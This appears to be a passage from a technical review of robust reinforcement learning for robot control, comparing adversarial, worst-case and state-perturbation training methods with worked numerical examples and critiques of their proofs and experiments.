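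They then changed the torso mass of the robots, or the mass of the pendulum, without further training. RARL's returns fell less than TRPO's as the mass moved away from its training value, and the same was true for friction. When they changed mass and friction together on the hopper and half-cheetah, RARL did better than TRPO for most combinations. They show these results only in plots.

Pinto and colleagues compared their policy with one trained without any disturbance. They did not test random forces or domain randomization over mass and friction, either of which might have produced some of the same improvement.

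### Replacing or shifting the action

Tessler and colleagues let the opponent act through the robot's motors. In the replaced-action version, the robot carries out the policy's action a with probability 1 − α and the opponent's action ā with probability α. In the shifted-action version, it always carries out the mixture (1 − α)a + αā. The engineer chooses only α, which determines the uncertainty set.

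A shifted-action opponent can reproduce some changes in dynamics exactly. Suppose a motor can push a 2 kg block with up to 10 N. At full power, the block accelerates at 5 m/s², but if the real block weighs 2.5 kg, it accelerates at only 4 m/s². An opponent with α = 0.2 reproduces this by always choosing zero force, because the simulated block then receives 0.8 × 10 = 8 N. The match holds for every force the policy might choose. A RARL adversary would need to push back with 2 N at full power and 1 N at half power, but it must choose its force before it knows the motor command.

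Action disturbances cannot imitate a lighter block at full power. If the real block weighs 1.6 kg, it accelerates at 6.25 m/s² at full power. The simulated block would need 12.5 N to match that, but no mixture of permitted motor forces exceeds 10 N. A RARL adversary could supply the missing 2.5 N. Action disturbances also cannot imitate a gust of wind on a part that no motor moves.

With replaced actions, the distribution of the next state becomes

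(1 − α) P(·|s,a) + α P(·|s,ā).

Tessler and colleagues show that this is a robust MDP with a convex, rectangular uncertainty set. The new distribution is within a total variation distance α of the original, but the opponent can reach fewer outcomes than the full total variation set allows, because it can only send the robot to states that one of the robot's actions could lead to.

This version also has a deterministic optimal policy. At each step either the policy's action or the opponent's takes effect, so neither side gains by randomizing. When the opponent shifts the policy's action instead, randomizing may help. Suppose α = 0.5, actions lie between −1 and 1, and the reward is the distance of the executed action from zero. If the policy always chooses 1, the opponent chooses −1 and the reward is zero. If the policy chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is 0.5 whatever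 the opponent does.

For replaced actions, Tessler and colleagues prove that the following procedure converges:

1. Find the best policy against the current opponent.
2. In each state, find the opponent action that most reduces the return, looking one step ahead and using the current values after that.
3. Move the opponent a fraction η of the way towards those actions.

Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − η + γη. With γ = 0.99, the error halves within about 69 rounds if η = 1 and within about 690 if η = 0.1.

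The neural-network version replaces the exact solution in step 1 with a few gradient steps. It builds on DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm with a deterministic policy. Tessler and colleagues call this version a heuristic, and even the exact procedure has no proof for shifted actions.

Tessler and colleagues tuned the settings on the hopper, with five training runs per setting. They tested each policy for 100 episodes at masses not used in training. Replaced actions worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. With shifted actions, slight changes in the settings could change performance radically. They used the chosen settings on other tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and both versions beat ordinary DDPG on most of them, even without disturbances. But on the inverted pendulum, replaced-action training did worse than ordinary training. They suggest that the opponent was too strong for a balancing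 task, or that settings tuned on the hopper did not suit the pendulum.

Two further experiments examined what the opponent contributes. In one, the opponent did not interfere while the robot collected data, but the learning updates still took it into account. Shifted-action training kept most of its advantage, while replaced-action training needed the interference as well. In the other, the opponent received more updates than the policy, and performance fell. In theory, which side is optimised more thoroughly should not matter for replaced actions, but the policy also received fewer updates than before, which may explain the drop.

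*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a competing method, reports that replaced-action training lacked robustness in its own tests.

### How alternating training can fail

Training aims for an equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can do better by changing only its own. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that an equilibrium is hard to find with neural networks because the objective is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other. Gradient steps may converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, or not converge at all.

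Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, removed most of these difficulties and found that training could still fail. They studied linear systems with a quadratic cost, where, under standard conditions, every point at which both gradients are zero is an equilibrium. They also assumed exact gradients. One of their systems has a single state variable:

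x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t.

The controller chooses u to minimise the total cost, and the adversary chooses the disturbance w to maximise it. The cost at each step is x² + u² − 2.07w², where the last term penalises the adversary for large disturbances.

Suppose training starts with the controller u = 4.6x. Without a disturbance, the state shrinks to 63% of its size at each step, so the controller looks safe. But if the adversary chooses w = −2.5x, the next state is 1.005x, so the state grows without limit. The adversary's penalty for this disturbance is about 13x² per step, less than the controller's cost of about 22x², so the total cost also grows without limit. When Zhang and colleagues updated the adversary from this starting point, the adversary went straight into the unstable region.

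A stronger starting controller, u = 6.6x, avoids that problem. The adversary's best reply is w = 2.56x, and the system stays stable. A different problem arises in the next phase, when the adversary is fixed and the controller improves against it. The fixed adversary incurs a penalty of 13.6x² per step. A weak controller such as u = 3x incurs a cost of only 10x², so the net cost is negative, and the controller can lower it further by keeping x large. Once u falls below about 2.92x, the state grows without limit.

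This second failure depends on the penalty for large disturbances. RARL's robot tasks limit the opponent's force instead, so they do not create the same incentive. The first failure is more relevant to them, because a limited force can still topple a robot that is barely staying upright.

Zhang and colleagues propose training the adversary fully against the current controller, making one small update to the controller, then retraining the adversary from scratch. Their proof requires the initial controller to be robustly stabilising, which roughly means that the adversary has a best reply and the system stays stable under it. If the controller's steps are small enough, every later controller is also robustly stabilising, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium, which is about u = 5.5x in the example. The disturbance may be a nonlinear function of the state, but the system must be linear.

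Finding a suitable starting controller is a separate problem. To find one, Zhang and colleagues use methods from H∞ control, a branch of control theory that limits the effect of the worst disturbance. In the example, once they moved the initial controller into the safe region, training reached the equilibrium even when they updated both players at the same time.

Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, point out that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. They therefore constrain training with a dissipation condition, another idea from H∞ control. A standard form is

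V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ≤ g²|w_t|² − |z_t|².

Here V is a non-negative measure of stored energy (unrelated to the value function), w is the disturbance, and z is the deviation that the controller should keep small. Adding up the inequality over a run shows that the total squared deviation is at most the initial stored energy plus g² times the total squared disturbance, so a limited disturbance can cause only a limited deviation.

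Zhai and colleagues report that, in MuJoCo and a flight simulator, the constraint made policies more robust to changed environments and allowed training against stronger adversaries. They also flew a real quadcopter with a policy trained only in simulation, which outperformed a PID controller, the standard feedback controller in industry. The flight test is good evidence that the policy transfers, but it does not show how much the constraint contributed, because a PID controller differs from the learned policy in almost every other way.

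Even stable training can produce an overly cautious policy. If standing still is safer than walking under the strongest pushes, the protagonist may learn not to walk, even if the target environment has no such pushes. With still stronger pushes, every policy might fail, leaving the protagonist nothing to learn. Pinto and colleagues warn about this. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists instability and poor convergence among the reasons for new work.

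### Solving one fixed environment at a time

Zouitine and colleagues avoid the moving opponent. Their method, Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), trains against a growing list of environments, each of which stays fixed:

1. Train a policy and critic for one environment with an ordinary algorithm.
2. For each state and action, take the lowest value that any critic so far assigns. The candidate policy chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.
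3. Search the uncertainty set for the environment in which the candidate has its lowest return.
4. Stop if that return matches the critics' prediction for the starting state. Otherwise, add the environment to the list and return to step 1.

In a small grid world with 25 possible wind strengths, IWOCS found the worst one after two rounds and reached the same value as robust value iteration.

The convergence proof mentioned earlier uses only the fact that adding a critic can lower the value estimates, but not below the true robust value. The proof would also hold if step 3 picked environments at random, so it does not show that choosing the worst one helps.

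The two-button example shows how IWOCS can get stuck. Each critic assumes that the agent will act optimally for one known wiring from the next decision onwards. With γ = 0.9, it therefore gives the wrong button a value of 3.84, based on pressing the right one from then on. Each button is wrong under one of the wirings, so both get 3.84. But a deterministic policy that always presses the same button earns nothing under the other wiring. If those two wirings are the whole uncertainty set, both are already on the list and the algorithm has no others to add.

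For robots, Zouitine and colleagues train each policy with SAC and search for bad environments with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly tries a group of parameter values and moves towards the most damaging ones. The method uses a critic only in states that resemble the critic's training experience. If no critic meets this condition, the robot uses a policy trained with domain randomization.

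The experiments covered 11 combinations of robot and uncertainty set in MuJoCo, each with two or three uncertain parameters, such as mass and friction, and ten training runs. Scores in the table are scaled so that 0 is the worst-case return of TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm trained only in the default simulator, and 1 is that of M2TD3, which trains an opponent to choose the simulator's parameters. The grid version of IWOCS searches a fixed grid instead of using CMA-ES.

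| Task | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | IWOCS | IWOCS, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 parameters | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 6.34 | **6.52** |
| Half-cheetah, 2 parameters | −0.05 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.75 | **1.13** |
| Walker, 3 parameters | −0.10 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 2.10 | **2.33** |
| Ant, 2 parameters | −1.32 | 0.02 | **1.00** | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.88 | **2.04** |

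On average, RARL's worst-case return was no better than ordinary TD3's. Its adversary applied forces, but the tests changed mass and friction, which domain randomization and M2TD3 had varied directly during training. When an engineer can name the uncertain parameters, varying them seems better than adding forces.

One of the two IWOCS versions had the highest worst-case score on seven of the 11 tasks. The average overstates the typical gain because much of it comes from the two hopper tasks. Without them, the average falls from 1.88 to 1.08 for the CMA-ES version and from 2.04 to 1.22 for the grid version. IWOCS did badly on the ant, perhaps because the range of dynamics included almost zero mass and friction, which made the ant's movements chaotic.

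The grid version tests whether CMA-ES misses bad environments. Its slightly higher average suggests that CMA-ES sometimes does, although a grid becomes impractical with many parameters. Ten runs on a humanoid task give more direct evidence about repeated worst-case search. In six, the candidate's worst-case return rose from 56,700 to between 68,800 and 74,600 as the list grew. In the other four, the search found the same worst environment again after one round of training, and the return stayed at 56,700.

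IWOCS also had a higher average return than domain randomization, scoring 3.01 against 1.21 on a similar scale. Zouitine and colleagues attribute this partly to the domain-randomized policy that IWOCS switches to in unfamiliar states, so the gain does not come only from preparing for the worst case.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, replace the adversary's forces with a change in how much each possible outcome counts. Their method, RAPO, uses the dual formula for KL sets given earlier, with η in place of 1/λ. A larger η gives more weight to next states with low values. Each round of training has five steps:

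1. Run the policy in the nominal simulator and store the transitions.
2. For each stored state and action, sample several next states from a group of simulators with different physical parameters, and value them with the critic.
3. Predict η with a neural network called AdvNet, adjust it by bisection to fit the KL limit, and use the formula to compute a pessimistic next value.
4. Update the policy and critic with PPO, using these pessimistic values.
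5. Give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly, within a second KL limit.

Step 5, which Kim and Sreenath call Boltzmann reweighting, multiplies each simulator's original weight by exp(−J/τ), where J is the policy's estimated return in that simulator and τ sets how strongly the weights respond to J. If three equally weighted simulators have returns of 100, 100 and 10 and τ = 100, the one with a return of 10 gets 55% of the weight. The other two get 22% each, so the policy still trains on them.

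AdvNet avoids solving for η from scratch each time. Kim and Sreenath prove that a small error in η causes an error in the backed-up value proportional to the square of the error in η. In the earlier example with next states worth 10 and 0, the best η is about 0.081 and the worst expected value is 8.00. Using η = 0.1 gives 7.97, which is close, but a larger error can matter much more, as η = 0.01 gives 4.5. AdvNet's loss favours lower values, whereas the formula takes the maximum over η, so a good result depends on the bisection step.

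They also prove that the pessimistic backup remains a contraction when AdvNet's prediction is imperfect, but this does not guarantee that PPO finds the best policy.

Kim and Sreenath argue that earlier adversarial methods can miss bad dynamics between the environments they sample, and that the dual avoids this by covering every distribution within the KL limit. In practice, though, step 2 draws a limited number of next states, and reweighting them cannot produce an outcome that none of the simulators produced. They report that RAPO outperformed other robust methods in their experiments, including under dynamics outside the training range.

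They also criticise methods that use only the lowest-valued next state. Putting all the weight on the worst of ten equally likely samples requires a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3, roughly 50 times the limit in the earlier example.

### Using the worst of several learned models

A fixed dataset may be all that is available, with no simulator and no opportunity to run the robot. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, apply a worst-case backup to this setting, known as offline reinforcement learning. Their method, RRPI, works as follows:

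1. Train several transition models on the same data.
2. For each state and action, compute the backup with every model and keep the lowest result.
3. Train the critic towards these results, using both real and model-generated transitions.
4. Update the policy towards actions with higher critic values, while penalising large changes from the previous policy.
5. Make the new policy the reference for the next update, and repeat from step 2.

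The models should agree where data are plentiful. Suppose five models estimate the value of a familiar action at 49, 50, 50, 51 and 52, and the value of an unfamiliar one at 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The averages are almost equal, but the lowest estimates are 49 and 20, so RRPI ranks the familiar action higher.

Lin and colleagues prove that, with exact optimisation, the worst-case return never falls from one update to the next. Each update maximises a score, which is the worst-case return minus a KL penalty for changing the policy. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the best new policy's score is at least as high as the old policy's worst-case return. The penalty is never negative, so the new policy's worst-case return is at least as high as its score. Each new policy's worst case is the minimum over the whole uncertainty set, so the proof still holds when a different environment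 becomes the worst. MRPO's proof relies on the assumption that such a change would do little harm. Lin and colleagues also prove convergence to an optimal robust policy.

The practical algorithm approximates the critic, the policy and the uncertainty set, so neither result applies to it directly. The guarantee would also not cover a real environment outside the set, and models trained on the same data may all miss the same rare transitions.

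The experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with four training runs per dataset. Scores are 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert. RRPI had the highest average score of the eight methods on four of the 12 half-cheetah and hopper datasets. It scored 109.4 on data from a medium-quality hopper policy, compared with 107.4 for the next best method. On expert half-cheetah data, it scored 90.7, while the best method scored 107.2.

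Lin and colleagues also found that RRPI assigned lower values where its models were more uncertain. Taking the lowest of several predictions tends to have this effect by design, so the finding confirms that the mechanism works as intended, but not that the policy is more robust. D4RL tests each policy in the same simulator that produced the data, so the scores measure how well RRPI handles missing data. They don't show how well it would control a robot whose mass or friction had changed since the data were collected.

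## Can a policy be made robust without saying in advance what may change?

State-conservative policy optimization (SCPO) trains a policy in one ordinary simulator, without a list of parameters to vary or a second policy to disturb the robot. Kuang and colleagues reason that a change in the dynamics can affect the robot only by changing which state comes next. They therefore train the policy to do well from states close to the ones the simulator produces, whatever might cause the difference. In their tests, policies trained this way coped better with changed mass and friction, although training had varied neither. The engineer must still choose how far the next state may move and how to measure that distance, so the method needs some advance knowledge.

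### Moving the next state

In the earlier example of a motor pushing a block, the simulated 2 kg block gains 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second at full power, and the real 2.5 kg block gains 0.4 m/s. A 2 N headwind or 2 N of extra friction would have the same effect as the extra mass. A policy that copes with any velocity within 0.1 m/s of the simulated one can therefore handle all three changes without anyone specifying them in advance.

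The drawback is that the same margin applies everywhere. With the motor off and no friction, a heavy block coasts just as a light one does, but the policy must still allow for an error of 0.1 m/s.

The formal version starts from a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a Wasserstein distance ε of the simulator's. Unlike a KL set, this set includes dynamics that lead to next states the simulator never produces.

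As with total variation and KL sets, a dual formula avoids a search through all the distributions. For the first-order Wasserstein distance, the worst expected next value is

max_{λ≥0} { E_{s̃∼p₀}[ min_{s'} ( V(s') + λ d(s',s̃) ) ] − λε }.

Here s̃ is a next state from the simulator, s' is the state to which the opponent moves it, and d is the distance between them. λ is the penalty per unit of distance.

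For example, suppose the simulator always produces the same next state. States less than 10 units from it, including the state itself, are worth 100, and all others are worth 0. With ε = 0.01, the opponent can move 0.001 of the probability 10 units, which lowers the expected next value to 99.9. In the dual formula, λ = 5 gives 49.95, λ = 10 gives 99.9 and λ = 20 gives 99.8, so the maximum is also 99.9.

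The dual still requires a search through the whole state space for every next state. Kuang and colleagues replace it with a search of the immediate surroundings:

min_{s'∈B_ε(s̃)} V(s'),

where the ball B_ε(s̃) contains every state within ε of s̃.

### The state-conservative objective

The state-conservative objective applies this displacement at every step of a run:

1. The opponent moves the current state to the worst state within ε.
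2. The policy observes the displaced state, chooses an action there and collects the reward.
3. The source dynamics produce the next state, starting from the displaced one, and the process repeats.

Displacements can therefore add up. If the opponent moves the robot 1 mm in the same direction at each step, the robot is 10 cm off course after 100 steps. A sensor error, by contrast, would not move the robot.

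The corresponding Bellman operator is

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E_{s̃∼p₀(·|s,a)} [ min_{s'∈B_ε(s̃)} Σ_{a'} π(a'|s') Q(s',a') ].

With ε = 0, this is the ordinary backup for a fixed policy. With a positive ε, the objective favours states whose nearby states also have high values. Suppose a robot can take a path 1 cm from a drop, with a value of 100, or a longer path 10 cm from it, with a value of 95. If ε is 2 cm, the worst state near the first path is over the edge, so the second path scores higher.

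The operator is a contraction for the same reason as the robust backup, so applying it repeatedly converges to a single set of values. Kuang and colleagues' published proof omits the factor γ in its last lines, so it shows only that the difference between two sets of values does not grow. Restoring the factor completes the proof.

### When this equals the Wasserstein worst case

In the example with the 10-unit jump, the state ball contains only states worth 100, so the state-conservative calculation gives 100 instead of 99.9. The difference grows over a run. If a robot earns 1 per step until such a jump and nothing afterward, a 0.001 probability of jumping at each step lowers its return from 100 to about 91 when γ = 0.99. The Wasserstein set includes this rare jump, but the state ball excludes it at any radius below 10.

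Kuang and colleagues state that the two objectives are equal when transitions are deterministic. This is true if the opponent must also choose deterministic transitions, but a deterministic simulator alone is not enough. The simulator in the jump example is deterministic, yet the opponent does better by splitting the probability between two places.

The opponent would gain nothing by splitting the probability if the value function were convex, meaning that the value halfway between two states is never above the average of their values. Moving all the probability to the average position would then work at least as well. Kuang and colleagues therefore assume convexity when they derive the ball from the dual. They note that it can hold for finite tasks with linear, deterministic rewards, transitions and policies, but need not hold in general. For a balancing robot, the value is usually highest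 near the upright position and falls on both sides, so it curves the opposite way near the top.

The Wasserstein ball and the state ball also differ when the dynamics are random, even if the value function is convex. Suppose a foot lands in one of two places with equal probability. A Wasserstein radius of 1 cm limits the average displacement, so the opponent can move one landing place by 2 cm and leave the other unchanged. A state ball of the same radius limits each displacement to 1 cm.

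Moving every possible next state by at most ε keeps the dynamics inside the Wasserstein set. The state-conservative objective is therefore an exact worst case over a smaller set within it, except that the objective also displaces the starting state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) likewise describes state perturbation as a special case of transition perturbation. A guarantee for the smaller set does not extend to the full Wasserstein set, where the worst-case return can be lower.

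### From a nearby search to a gradient penalty

Searching the ball for every stored state would slow training considerably, so SCPO estimates the lowest value from the slope of the value function. Let U(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's actions in state s. For a small displacement, U changes approximately in proportion to its gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each number in the state:

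U(s') ≈ U(s) + Σ_i (∂U/∂s_i)(s'_i − s_i).

SCPO measures distance by the largest change in any one number, so the opponent can change all of them by up to ε at once. To lower U as much as possible, the opponent moves each number by the full ε in the direction that reduces the value. The result is

U(s) − ε‖∇U(s)‖₁,

where the 1-norm ‖∇U(s)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the gradient is (200, −50, 0) and ε = 0.005, the opponent lowers the first number, which costs 1, and raises the second, which costs 0.25. The third has no effect, so the penalty is 1.25.

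The straight-line estimate can miss a danger where the value peaks. Suppose the value is 100 − 40,000x², where x is the robot's lean. At x = 0 the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero, but a displacement of 0.005 lowers the value to 99. Kuang and colleagues plotted a trained SAC critic around a randomly chosen Hopper state and found it close to linear over displacements of this size. This supports the approximation in typical states but is little evidence about states where the robot is about to fall.

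For a given ε, the size of the penalty also depends on the units, because a slope per degree is much smaller than the same slope per radian. Kuang and colleagues therefore rescale each number in the state using its mean and standard deviation in data from an earlier SAC run. An ε of 0.005 then permits a displacement of half a percent of a standard deviation, which is 0.01 radians per second for a joint whose velocity has a standard deviation of 2 radians per second.

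The gradient penalty is one of several regularizers that offer protection without requiring a list of possible physical changes. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a bonus for spreading visits over many states. It proves that training with this bonus is exactly equivalent to optimizing for the worst case over changed rewards, but it proves only a lower bound on performance when the dynamics change.

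### Where the penalty enters SAC

Kuang and colleagues add the penalty to both parts of SAC and call the result SC-SAC. The critic learns to predict

r + γ [ Q(s',a') − ε‖∇_s Q(s',a')‖₁ − α ln π(a'|s') ],

where s' is the next state from the simulator, a' is an action the policy samples there, and α sets the size of SAC's bonus for random actions. The actor learns to maximise

Q(s,a) − ε‖∇_s Q(s,a)‖₁ − α ln π(a|s),

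averaged over stored states and sampled actions. In both formulas, Q is the lower estimate of two critic networks, as in ordinary SAC. Both versions of the paper print the formulas without the norm sign, which would subtract a list of slopes from a single number, but the derivation shows that the norm belongs there.

Suppose one action has a value of 300 and a penalty of 1.25, while another has a value of 299.5 and a penalty of 0.25. Leaving aside the bonus for random actions, SAC favors the first and SC-SAC the second. The critic also includes later penalties in the values of earlier states. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1.25 at every future step would lower the value by about 124.

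Using sampled actions makes the penalty somewhat stricter than the one in the derivation. Suppose the policy chooses equally between two actions whose values change with the state at slopes of 100 and −100. The average value does not change with the state, so the derived penalty is zero. SC-SAC computes the penalty for each sampled action separately, which gives 0.5 when ε = 0.005.

Kuang and colleagues suggest starting the tuning with an ε that makes the penalty about 0.5% of the original objective. A penalty of exactly 0.5% of the value in every state would only have the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.985. The penalty makes a policy prefer stable states only if it is proportionally larger in unstable ones.

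### An error in the policy improvement proof

Before introducing neural networks, Kuang and colleagues describe an exact policy iteration algorithm. It computes the state-conservative values of the current policy, chooses a new policy from them and repeats. In Proposition 3, they claim that the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's for every state and action. The following counterexample shows that the claim is false as printed. The counterexample and the correction are this reference's own.

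The printed rule chooses the new policy in state s by solving

max_π min_{s'∈B_ε(s)} Σ_a π(a) Q_old(s',a).

It looks for one distribution over actions that does well throughout the ball. In the objective, however, the policy observes the displaced state, so it can choose a different action for each displaced state.

Suppose the starting state has only one action, which gives no reward and leads to state x. Another state, y, lies within ε of x. In x, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In y, these rewards are reversed. Either action ends the episode. The old policy goes left in x and right in y, so it receives a reward of 1 whichever state the opponent chooses. With γ = 0.9, the first action is worth 0.9.

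If the new policy goes left with probability q in both states, it earns q in x and 1 − q in y. The printed rule therefore gives q = 0.5 for x and, by the same calculation, for y. The new policy then earns 0.5 in either state, so the value of the first action falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

The proof assumes that the new policy does at least as well as the old one throughout the ball. But the rule compares only fixed distributions, which excludes the old policy because it acts differently in x and y. This restriction would make sense for a sensor error, where the policy has no access to the true state.

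Ordinary greedy improvement repairs the proof. In each state s', the new policy chooses the actions with the highest Q_old(s',a). The new policy's average value is then at least as high as the old policy's in every state, so its lowest value in any ball is at least as high too, and the rest of the proof works. In the example, the new policy keeps going left in x and right in y.

SC-SAC does not use the faulty rule. Its actor loss comes from an objective in which the policy acts on the displaced state. But the corrected proof assumes exact values and an exact choice of actions, so it does not guarantee that SC-SAC improves at every update.

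### Tests with changed mass and friction

Kuang and colleagues tested SC-SAC on four MuJoCo tasks with five training runs each. Training took 200,000 steps for the inverted double pendulum and one million for the other tasks. They then changed mass and friction together, over these ranges relative to the training values:

| Task | Mass | Friction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.2–1.6 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Walker2d | 0.5–1.3 | 0.4–1.8 |
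| Half-cheetah | 0.6–1.3 | 0.1–2.7 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 0.6–2.6 | 0.4–2.4 |

The evaluation used 160 episodes for each combination of mass and friction, with eight episodes for each of four policies taken from late in each training run. SC-SAC kept high returns over a wider range of settings than SAC. The two learned almost equally well in the unchanged simulator, so SC-SAC gained robustness with little loss of performance there.

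They also drew mass and friction from bell-shaped distributions, which made extreme changes rare, and collected 100,000 returns per task. SC-SAC's returns were more concentrated at high values on the hopper, walker and half-cheetah. The two methods performed similarly on the double pendulum because only very large changes affected performance.

These changes were probably much larger than the displacements allowed in the training objective. For example, if a joint normally gains 0.5 radians per second in one step and extra mass reduces this gain by a fifth, the next velocity is off by 0.1 radians per second, ten times the displacement permitted in the earlier example. Kuang and colleagues do not report how far their changes moved the next state. The training opponent can push in the worst direction at every step, which extra mass does not do, and this may partly make up for the small radius.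 But if the changes fall outside the ball, the good results are experimental evidence and do not follow from the worst-case objective.

Performance also depends on the choice of ε. Kuang and colleagues tuned it on the hopper, where 0.005 did best, and used that value for all four tasks, so the other three tasks better test whether the setting transfers. Values between 0.001 and 0.005 gave similar results, but 0.01 or more could produce poor policies even in the unchanged simulator. Adding the penalty to both the critic and the actor worked better than adding it to either alone.

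SC-SAC took about 32% more training time than SAC. On the hopper, 1,000 steps took 22.8 seconds instead of 17.3. The extra time goes into computing gradients, and the method needs no additional simulator runs.

### Comparisons with action-robust training and randomization

On most tasks, SC-SAC had higher average returns than SAC with action-robust training. In the action-robust version, an opponent replaced the policy's action 10% of the time, which lowered performance on several tasks even in the unchanged simulator. Kuang and colleagues tuned ε for SC-SAC but kept the opponent's settings from the original implementation, which used a different base algorithm. Tuning both methods would have made the comparison fairer.

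The comparison with domain randomization used one set of policies trained with random mass and another trained with random friction. Each set did well when the test changed the parameter varied in training, but poorly when the test changed the other. SC-SAC coped with changes to either parameter. The published results cover friction on the hopper and mass on the double pendulum.

This supports the claim that SCPO helps when the engineer has varied the wrong parameter. It does not show that SCPO is better than randomization in general, because Kuang and colleagues did not test varying both mass and friction, as an engineer unsure about both would normally do.

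All the target environments were simulators with different mass or friction. Kuang and colleagues cited wear and aerodynamic effects as reasons for a method that needs no model of the disturbance, but tested neither.

### Limiting the average displacement instead

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) also moves the next state, but limits the average size of the displacement. In the example with two landing places, its opponent can apply all of the allowed displacement to one of them, as a Wasserstein opponent can.

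Their Theorem 1 states that this gives exactly the worst case over a set of dynamics defined by transport cost, a generalisation of Wasserstein distance. However, the opponent in the theorem sends each next state to a single place. A deterministic simulator gives it only one next state to move, so it cannot produce the small chance of a 10-unit jump. In that example the theorem's formula gives 100, while the worst value over the set is 99.9. The equality therefore holds only if some worst case does not split the probability of any single next state.

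In the algorithm, a neural network proposes a displacement for each state variable as a percentage of that variable's ordinary change. If a block would ordinarily gain 0.5 m/s, a 20% reduction makes it gain 0.4 m/s, as extra mass would. When the motor is off and the velocity is constant, the network leaves the velocity unchanged, which is also what extra mass would do. But the network cannot reproduce a push on a stationary robot, because the robot's ordinary change is zero and so is any percentage of it.

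The method collects ordinary experience during training, then changes the stored next states before the critics use them. The robot never has to undergo the disturbances, so the method is better suited to training on real hardware.

Queeney and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks that limit safety costs, such as how often the robot may enter unsafe states. They used five training runs per task and an average displacement of 2%. Rewards and costs in the table are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which enforces the limit only in the training environment.

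| Training method | Test cases within the safety limit | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next-state displacement | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Action-robust, opponent acts 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Action-robust, opponent acts 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |

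Randomizing the wrong parameter was barely safer than standard training. Randomizing the right one gave the highest reward but fewer safe results than displacement, even though its training covered half of the test environments. One likely reason is that randomization optimizes average performance, while displacement trains the policy for a worst case.

Action-robust training also needs no list of parameters, and with the stronger opponent it was as safe as displacement. But it earned a lower reward and led to more unsafe behaviour during training, when the opponent interfered with the robot.

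### Can this make a policy too cautious?

In *Revisiting Domain Randomization via Relaxed State-Adversarial Policy Optimization*, Lien, Hsieh and Wang (2023) object that always using the worst nearby state can prevent a policy from learning to reach good states. If a good state has a bad neighbour, the update uses only the neighbour's value, so the reward never propagates to states further away.

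Their example is a 4 × 4 grid. Each move costs 1, entering a trap costs 10, and reaching the goal costs nothing. After each move, the opponent can shift the agent to any adjacent cell. Take a cell from which moving up leads to a cell beside the goal. All values start at 0, and γ is 0.99. The value of moving up then changes as follows:

- In the first round it is −1.
- In the second it is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99.
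- In the third it is −1 + 0.99 × (−1.99) = −2.97.

The goal's value stays at 0 throughout, but it doesn't affect the update because other cells nearby have lower values. After 12 rounds, the agent starts to prefer moving towards the trap. By then the accumulated penalty for moving is about 11.4, more than the trap's penalty of 10, which probably helps explain the change.

The opponent in this example is unusually strong because it can move the agent as far as the agent can move itself, so it can undo every step towards the goal. The low values are therefore accurate for this opponent, and the problem is that the displacement is too large. It cannot be smaller than one cell on a grid, but it can be in continuous tasks. With ε = 0.005, SC-SAC lost almost no performance in the unchanged simulator.

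Lien and colleagues' method, relaxed state-adversarial policy optimization (RAPPO), mixes the ordinary next value with the worst nearby one:

αV(s̃) + (1 − α) min_{s'∈B_ε(s̃)} V(s').

In this formula, α is the weight on the ordinary outcome and is unrelated to SAC's bonus. If the next state is worth 10, its worst neighbour is worth 4 and α = 0.5, the mixture is 7. The method ignores disturbances when α = 1 and uses only the worst case when α = 0. In the grid world, the mixture lets the goal's value spread, and the agent learns to reach the goal.

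Lien and colleagues compare this with domain randomization. They prove that, for any policy and any distribution over displacement sizes up to ε, some α gives the same expected return as the average over that distribution. But that α can differ between policies, so the policy that is best for one fixed α need not be best for the average. The result also applies to random displacement sizes, not to random masses or friction values.

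### Adjusting the mixture during training

RAPPO alternates between two updates. It first improves the policy with PPO, using the current α, then runs the new policy and adjusts α to raise an estimated lower bound on the worst-case return. A higher α raises the return in the mixed environment but also moves that environment further from the worst case, so the bound includes a penalty for α.

The theoretical penalty is

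4γ(ε + δ)L_r α / (1 − γ)³,

where δ is the furthest the state can move in one ordinary step and L_r limits how quickly the reward changes with the state. A second penalty covers the change in policy. Lien and colleagues present the bound as tighter than MRPO's because the first penalty does not depend on the largest possible reward. However, it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99.

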